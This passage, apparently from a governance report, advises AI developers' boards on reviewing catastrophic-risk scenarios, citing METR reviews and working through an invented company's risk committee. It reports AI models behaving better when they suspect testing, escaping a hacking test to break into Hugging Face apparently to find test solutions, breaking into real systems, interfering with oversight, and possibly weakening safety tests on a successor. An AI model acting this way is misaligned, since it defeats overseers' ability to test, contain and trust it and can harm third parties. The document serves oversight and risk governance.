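This approach works best for dangers the company has already described. OpenAI had a definition of Critical cyber capability to compare Astra against. Nobody would have been trying to rule out an unlisted danger, so the company could not have treated it as real until it was ruled out.

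### What outside reviewers can find

People who didn't write the list may notice what is missing. METR did so in its May review, objecting that AI research could speed up dramatically before it was fully automated. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the overall direction. A model that couldn't replace a researcher could still contribute to this speed-up.

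By November the omission looked more important. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason. METR's staff disagreed among themselves on some points, and the acceleration may not extend to messier work. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although the catastrophic risk from them was low.

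Reviewers can also agree with a company's conclusion while doubting its methods. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of a different part of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

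A "low" risk rating should give directors little reassurance if the company's methods often miss high risks. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. The company's methods correctly give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, but they also give one 80% of the time when the risk is high. After a "low" rating, the board's estimate should fall only to about 8.6%. If the methods missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same rating would lower the estimate to about 1.2%. Directors should therefore ask reviewers what results they would expect if the company were wrong.

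An outside review is also limited by what the reviewers receive and what they may publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For the November review, METR had about 11 weeks of company data and interviewed employees. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

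The May review came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low partly because the public had already used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. This was reasonable evidence by May, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A board that wants an outside opinion to inform a release decision has to arrange the review before the release, when reviewers won't have that kind of evidence.

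### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so a good test result gives less assurance about how it will behave in ordinary use. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic when it reviewed an earlier company report on sabotage (METR, 2026). METR thought the models' awareness of testing might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists as one limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

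More tests of the same kind won't solve the problem, since a model that recognises one may recognise the others. Directors can ask for other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real work, or tests of whether the safeguards would contain it if it tried to cause harm. This evidence is imperfect too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. The filing also describes AI systems that tried to interfere with the mechanisms for evaluating or overseeing models.

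Models can also mistake reality for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the systems it broke into were real. A company that tests only whether models behave better when they are observed could miss this danger.

### Revising the scenarios after a surprise

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the solutions to the test.

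OpenAI had considered something very similar. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference on July 1 that models might try to take control of the computers they were running on because they were too eager to help. He described the strong isolation OpenAI used to prevent this, but the models got out by another route. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

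OpenAI also had practical warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff noticed models reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

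Even so, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include this test.

Some people at OpenAI had therefore imagined the event, but their concern didn't change how the company monitored the test. It is not publicly known whether a formal list of scenarios included such a breakout, or whether directors had ever seen such a list. Listing the scenario would have helped only if someone had reconsidered how plausible it was as the models improved and the warnings came in. The employees on duty in June had to decide whether to stop one test, and someone else should have been asking whether the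 company's view of what its models could do was out of date.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the investigation after the breach (OpenAI, 2026). The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, can use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

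When an event surprises a company, it should revise its scenarios to cover the broader problem behind the event. If a model escapes from a hacking test and attacks another company, the broader problem is that testing can itself cause harm, particularly where staff have turned off protections or assumed that a model is too weak to need them. A scenario based on that problem would also cover a biology test run by a contractor with the filters off, which a scenario limited to the escape would miss.

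A surprise at one company should also change other companies' scenario lists. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Directors could ask every quarter for the log and any resulting changes to the scenarios.

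Learning from surprises is the weakest of these approaches for the worst events. It depends on a small failure happening first, and an engineered pandemic might happen without a smaller failure first. For dangers like this, a company has to rely more on early precautions and outside criticism.

### Whether all this would paralyse a company

An executive could reasonably object that people can imagine endless disasters, and that a company that had to take them all seriously would never release anything and would lose its customers to a less careful competitor. Expected-value calculations can make this worse, because anyone can invent a scenario with a tiny probability and billions of deaths, and multiplying the two may make the scenario look more important than every ordinary danger.

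Different responses should require different amounts of evidence. Adding a one-line scenario to the list takes a few minutes, so almost any coherent idea can be included. Before staff spend a day discussing a scenario, someone should be able to describe a chain of causes that an expert could criticise. A full test might take weeks, so the scenario should also differ from the others in a way that could change what the company does. An expensive precaution, such as delaying a release, needs the strongest case, though not proof that the disaster will happen.

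The British climate guidance similarly expects more from firms with greater exposure to climate risk. A small developer whose models are far behind the best ones wouldn't need the same list as OpenAI, but it would need to revisit its list if it suddenly caught up.

Staff also need to know when to stop looking. They could set aside a fixed amount of time for unusual scenarios in each round, and finish early if several outsiders in a row suggest only variations that the same safeguards would handle the same way. They will still miss some dangers, but important scenarios can get lost in a list of 500, which is almost as bad as leaving them out.

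Directors should also consider the risks of precautions. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, so a long delay could leave hospitals and banks less secure. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such models, but the argument may still be right. Staff could also write a scenario for the delay, naming who would lose access, for how long, and what might happen to them.

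A temporary restriction should have a review date, when executives must present new evidence for keeping or lifting it. Some work may have to stop in the meantime, but not all for the same length of time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI examined each kind of paused work separately and let it resume when it met the new security rules, giving priority to safety research.

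## A scenario review by a board risk committee, worked through

Larkfield is an invented AI developer, with invented staff, figures and dates. Its technical staff have written 12 candidate scenarios for the next round of testing and propose to test five. On March 1, the four directors on its risk committee receive the list in a 14-page paper, which includes a reason for each exclusion and written objections from two employees. They meet on March 15 to review the list.

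| Candidate scenario | What staff propose |
|---|---|
| A novice gets weeks of help making a known pathogen | Test |
| A well-funded team of scientists develops a new toxin | Test |
| A criminal gang uses the model to shut down hospitals' computers | Test |
| A contractor uses an unfiltered version of the model to plan a chemical attack | Test |
| The model breaks out of a hacking test and disables a water company's controls | Test |
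| The novice chooses a different known pathogen | Leave out: the same filter should work in the same way |
| The novice uses an employer's account | Leave out: the same filter applies, with the same settings |
| The gang attacks ambulance dispatchers instead of hospitals | Leave out: the same safeguards should work in the same way |
| A terrorist group builds a nuclear weapon | Leave out: the group couldn't get the material, whatever the model told it |
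| The model secretly weakens the safety tests on its successor | Leave out: no reliable test exists |
| A dishonest employee copies the model and sells it to terrorists | Leave out: a limit on outgoing data would stop the copying |
| Scientists with no laboratory develop a new toxin | Leave out: they would have nowhere to run experiments |

Larkfield's board tolerates a combined chance of up to 1 in 10,000 a year that the company's models contribute to an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Staff estimate the chance of each of their five scenarios at 1 in 100,000 a year, which adds up to 1 in 20,000, half of what the board tolerates.

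### The directors' questions

The Federal Reserve expects bank directors to judge whether stress scenarios are current, severe enough and relevant to the bank's business. Larkfield's directors cover similar ground with more specific questions, which they send to staff ten days before the meeting:

- Which exclusions would you reverse if one of our safeguards failed?
- Which planned products and contracts did you know about when you wrote this list?
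- Why are all five estimates the same?
- Which estimate would change our decision if it were ten times higher?
- Have you relaxed any assumption since the last review, and did that follow a failed test?
- What happened to the two employees' objections?
- What would it cost to develop a test for a model that weakens the tests on its successor?

The question about safeguards leads the directors to the stolen-model scenario. Staff left it out only because they assumed that the data limit would work, but nobody has ever tried to get past the limit. The test is meant to find out whether a safeguard works, so assuming that it does is no reason to skip the test. Staff now put the scenario at 3 in 100,000.

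The question about planned products leads them to the excluded scenario about scientists with no laboratory. In January the full board approved a confidential service, due to launch on April 12, that will let customers send experiments designed by the model to an automated laboratory. Nobody told the staff who wrote the list. The staff's reason for excluding the scenario was correct given the products they knew about, but it will be wrong once the service opens. They put this scenario at 4 in 100,000.

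The committee restores both scenarios. The rule on adding and removing scenarios doesn't require it to show that either is likely. It accepts merging the three duplicates after checking that staff have counted them in the estimates for the versions they will test. This check is needed because merging scenarios saves a test but doesn't remove any risk. The committee also accepts the reason for leaving out the nuclear weapon scenario, a reason an outside physicist could check. The scenario about weakened safety tests stays on the list without an estimate and is marked as untested.

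### Adding up the estimates

The risks from the seven scenarios add up to 5 + 3 + 4, or 12 in 100,000 a year, which is above the tolerance of 10. Only the laboratory risk is new. An employee could have stolen the model before anyone counted that risk, so the directors' questions haven't made the company more dangerous.

Adding probabilities in this way assumes that the events are rare and separate. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a manual page for fault-tree software, warns that the method can give a total above 100% when the probabilities are large. For seven independent events with a 20% chance each, the probabilities add up to 140%, but the chance that at least one happens is about 79%. Larkfield's events are so rare that the error is tiny. If they are independent, the exact figure is 11.9994 in 100,000.

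Overlapping scenarios would make the total too high. For example, if the dishonest employee sold the model to the well-funded team, staff might count the same attack twice. If staff wrongly assumed in every scenario that someone answers alarms at night, all seven estimates could be too low.

A tenfold error in a single estimate matters far more than the method of adding.

| Case | Total per 100,000 a year | Tolerance of 10 |
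|---|---|---|
| The five scenarios that staff proposed | 5 | Within |
| The same five, if one is really ten times as likely | 14 | Above |
| All seven, with the full launch | 12 | Above |
| All seven, if the laboratory scenario is really ten times as likely | 48 | Above |
| All seven, if the laboratory scenario is really a tenth as likely | 8.4 | Within |

Tenfold errors are quite possible here. Staff explain that their five estimates are the same because they rounded each to the nearest power of ten. Each could therefore stand for anything from about 0.3 to 3 in 100,000, and five estimates at the top of that range would total about 15 in 100,000. The original list might have exceeded the tolerance even if rounding was the only error.

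Larkfield's directors keep the estimates but ask for ranges next time. They treat a total above 10 as a reason to act, but wouldn't take a lower one as proof of safety. They could instead decide that the numbers are worthless and stop asking for them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a similar reaction at the agency, where a calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success discouraged further calculations of this kind until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

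### From the total to a decision

The committee has to decide what to do because, under the division of decisions recommended earlier, executives can't accept a risk above the board's tolerance. It first orders tests of the two restored scenarios. Security staff will try to copy a dummy file the size of the model past the data limit. Outside biologists will send the laboratory service harmless experiments that resemble dangerous ones, to see whether its screening stops them. Two employees will have to approve any large transfer from the servers that hold the model until the security test is finished. This is a very small burden, so there is no reason to wait for the result.

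The launch is a harder decision. Cancelling it would reduce the total risk to 8 in 100,000. Postponing it would do the same, but only until the service opened, unless staff used the delay to fix problems. The directors therefore postpone the launch for four weeks so that staff can finish the tests. The service will then open only to 40 customers who already run licensed laboratories. Staff estimate that this limit would reduce the risk from the laboratory scenario from 4 to 1 in 100,000, and the total to 9 in 100,000.

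A total of 9 leaves almost no room for error, and if a single 1 in 100,000 estimate were ten times too low, the total would rise to 18. The directors rely more on the reason for the lower estimate, which is that these customers can already run such experiments and would gain little dangerous ability from the service. One director, Ruth Adeyemi, still votes against the limited launch. She wants to wait for an outside opinion because the staff who produced the lower estimate also left out the scenario.

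The *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) suggests that boards facing significant decisions consider extra steps, such as commissioning an independent report, appointing a devil's advocate or holding more meetings. Larkfield's committee hires a biosecurity specialist and a security firm. Both will see the 12 scenarios and the reasons for the exclusions, but won't see the staff's estimates until they have written their own, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

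The committee must also address why staff missed the laboratory scenario, or the same thing will happen at the next confidential launch. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, describes a weak response in its *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019). At one meeting, managers asked a company's board to ratify three actions they should have sought approval for beforehand. The directors "expressed concern" each time but ratified all three, and they let managers shape the review of what had gone wrong. Larkfield's committee instead orders the product team to send every launch plan to the head of safety when it sends the plan to the board.

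The next review will take place on June 14, or earlier if certain events happen. ASIC found that companies often had no consistent way to bring urgent risks to directors between meetings, so the committee also specifies who must alert directors and how quickly.

### A sample minute

*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), by the AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, recommends that the minutes of such a decision include the key points of discussion, the broad reasons for the decision, and significant questions with management's answers. If a director votes against a decision, the minutes should record the vote and explain why the majority disagreed. The guide advises against attributing ordinary remarks to individuals, partly because directors sometimes argue for a view they don't hold in order to test it.

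Larkfield's minute mostly follows this advice. It also records the dissenting director's reason, so the committee can check in June whether she was right.

> On March 15, Larkfield's risk committee reviewed 12 candidate catastrophic-risk scenarios and the reasons for leaving out seven, in a paper that directors received on March 1. Directors asked which exclusions depended on a safeguard and which planned products staff had known about. Management answered that nobody had tested the data limit and that staff had not known about the laboratory service. The committee added the stolen model and the scientists with no laboratory, which brought the list to seven scenarios. Staff estimate their combined probability at 12 in 100,000 a year with a full launch, against a tolerance of 10. Any of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and staff have no estimate for a model that weakens the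 tests on its successor. The committee made six decisions. (1) Staff will test both added scenarios by April 30. (2) From today, two employees must approve any large transfer from the model's servers. (3) The laboratory service will open on May 10 at the earliest, if its screening passes the test, and only to 40 customers with licensed laboratories. A wider launch needs this committee's approval. (4) Two outside reviewers will report by June 7. (5) The product team will send launch plans to the head of safety when it sends them to the board. (6) The committee will review the list again on June 14. The head of safety will tell the chair within a day, and the committee will meet within a week, if a safeguard fails a test, a planned product changes who can use the model or what it can do, staff weaken an assumption, or an incident at any developer fits none of the listed scenarios. The majority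 supported the limited launch because the 40 customers can already run such experiments. Ruth Adeyemi voted against decision 3 because no outside reviewer has checked the lower estimate for a limited launch.

### Signs that a review was empty

A committee can meet regularly and approve every list without affecting the tests. ASIC examined the 2018 minutes of risk committees at seven large Australian financial companies for signs of active oversight, such as asking questions, requesting more work and rejecting proposals. It found them in only 29% of the items that needed a decision, although the minutes were so brief that the directors may have done more than the minutes show.

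Someone checking an AI developer's scenario reviews, such as an internal auditor, could look for these warning signs:

- Over several reviews, no director has added a scenario.
- Staff give no reasons for exclusions, or give reasons that an outsider couldn't check.
- Staff eased an assumption after a failed test, as the Federal Reserve found at Silicon Valley Bank, and didn't show the result under the old assumption.
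- Papers arrive too late to read, or are too long.
- The report starts with the tests that went well. ASIC found one risk report that mostly put its green-rated risks first.
- The minutes record only that the committee "noted" the list.
- The company stays above its tolerance from one review to the next. ASIC found managers exceeding their boards' limits for months or years.

Board papers often arrive late. Pantelides (2026), in *Effective board reporting*, recommends sending them at least five working days before a meeting. Only 48% of the organisations surveyed always meet that deadline, and 17% rarely or never do. The average set of papers is 220 pages, and directors reportedly set aside about four hours to read it, or roughly 65 seconds a page. Most respondents (63%) weren't confident that anyone had read everything. These figures come from organisations that chose to assess their own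 reporting, so they may not represent boards in general.

The word "noted" doesn't show that anyone thought about the subject. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia warn that it is unlikely to persuade a court that directors properly considered an important risk. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* contrasts banks whose minutes explained how directors reached decisions with banks whose minutes were "very brief and opaque".

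None of these signs is conclusive. Staff may have written such a good list that directors had nothing to add, and a committee that knows what auditors look for could add one trivial scenario every time. The best check is to pick a few past additions and find out whether any of them changed a test, a safeguard or a launch.

### How this differs from an incident exercise

Published guidance on AI exercises for boards mostly covers the stage after a system has gone wrong. It recommends tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined incident. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, advises American directors to use them to test when staff must alert the board, how committees make decisions and whether the company's documentation is ready. He also warns that AI incidents differ from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, so a board that has rehearsed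 only for the latter may be unprepared.

The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) provides briefings, discussion prompts and a form for recording next steps. Participants need no technical expertise, because the exercises cover problems such as unclear accountability, misleading AI outputs and unreliable suppliers. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two American exercises in which government agencies, companies and foreign partners practised working together on AI security incidents.

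Participants in an exercise like this usually receive a scenario that someone else has chosen. They can learn how well the company would respond to the theft of a model, but they don't decide whether theft belongs on the list. In its guidance, EqualAI (2026) comes a little closer to a scenario review by asking directors to make sure the company has adequate processes for identifying AI risks, as well as for escalating and reducing them.

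Both kinds of work need clear triggers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out in February that there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. Staff told to "tell the board about any AI incident" would not know what to report, so Larkfield's minute describes particular events.

Larkfield could use its stolen-model scenario for a tabletop exercise in May. The facilitator announces that it is 11 p.m. on a Friday and an alarm has reported a large transfer from the model's servers. The participants have to say who can shut the servers down, who calls the government and when the committee's chair finds out. If nobody on duty has permission to shut the servers down, the company needs to fix that the same night. Staff should also revisit their estimate of 3 in 100,000 if they assumed that someone would stop the transfer.
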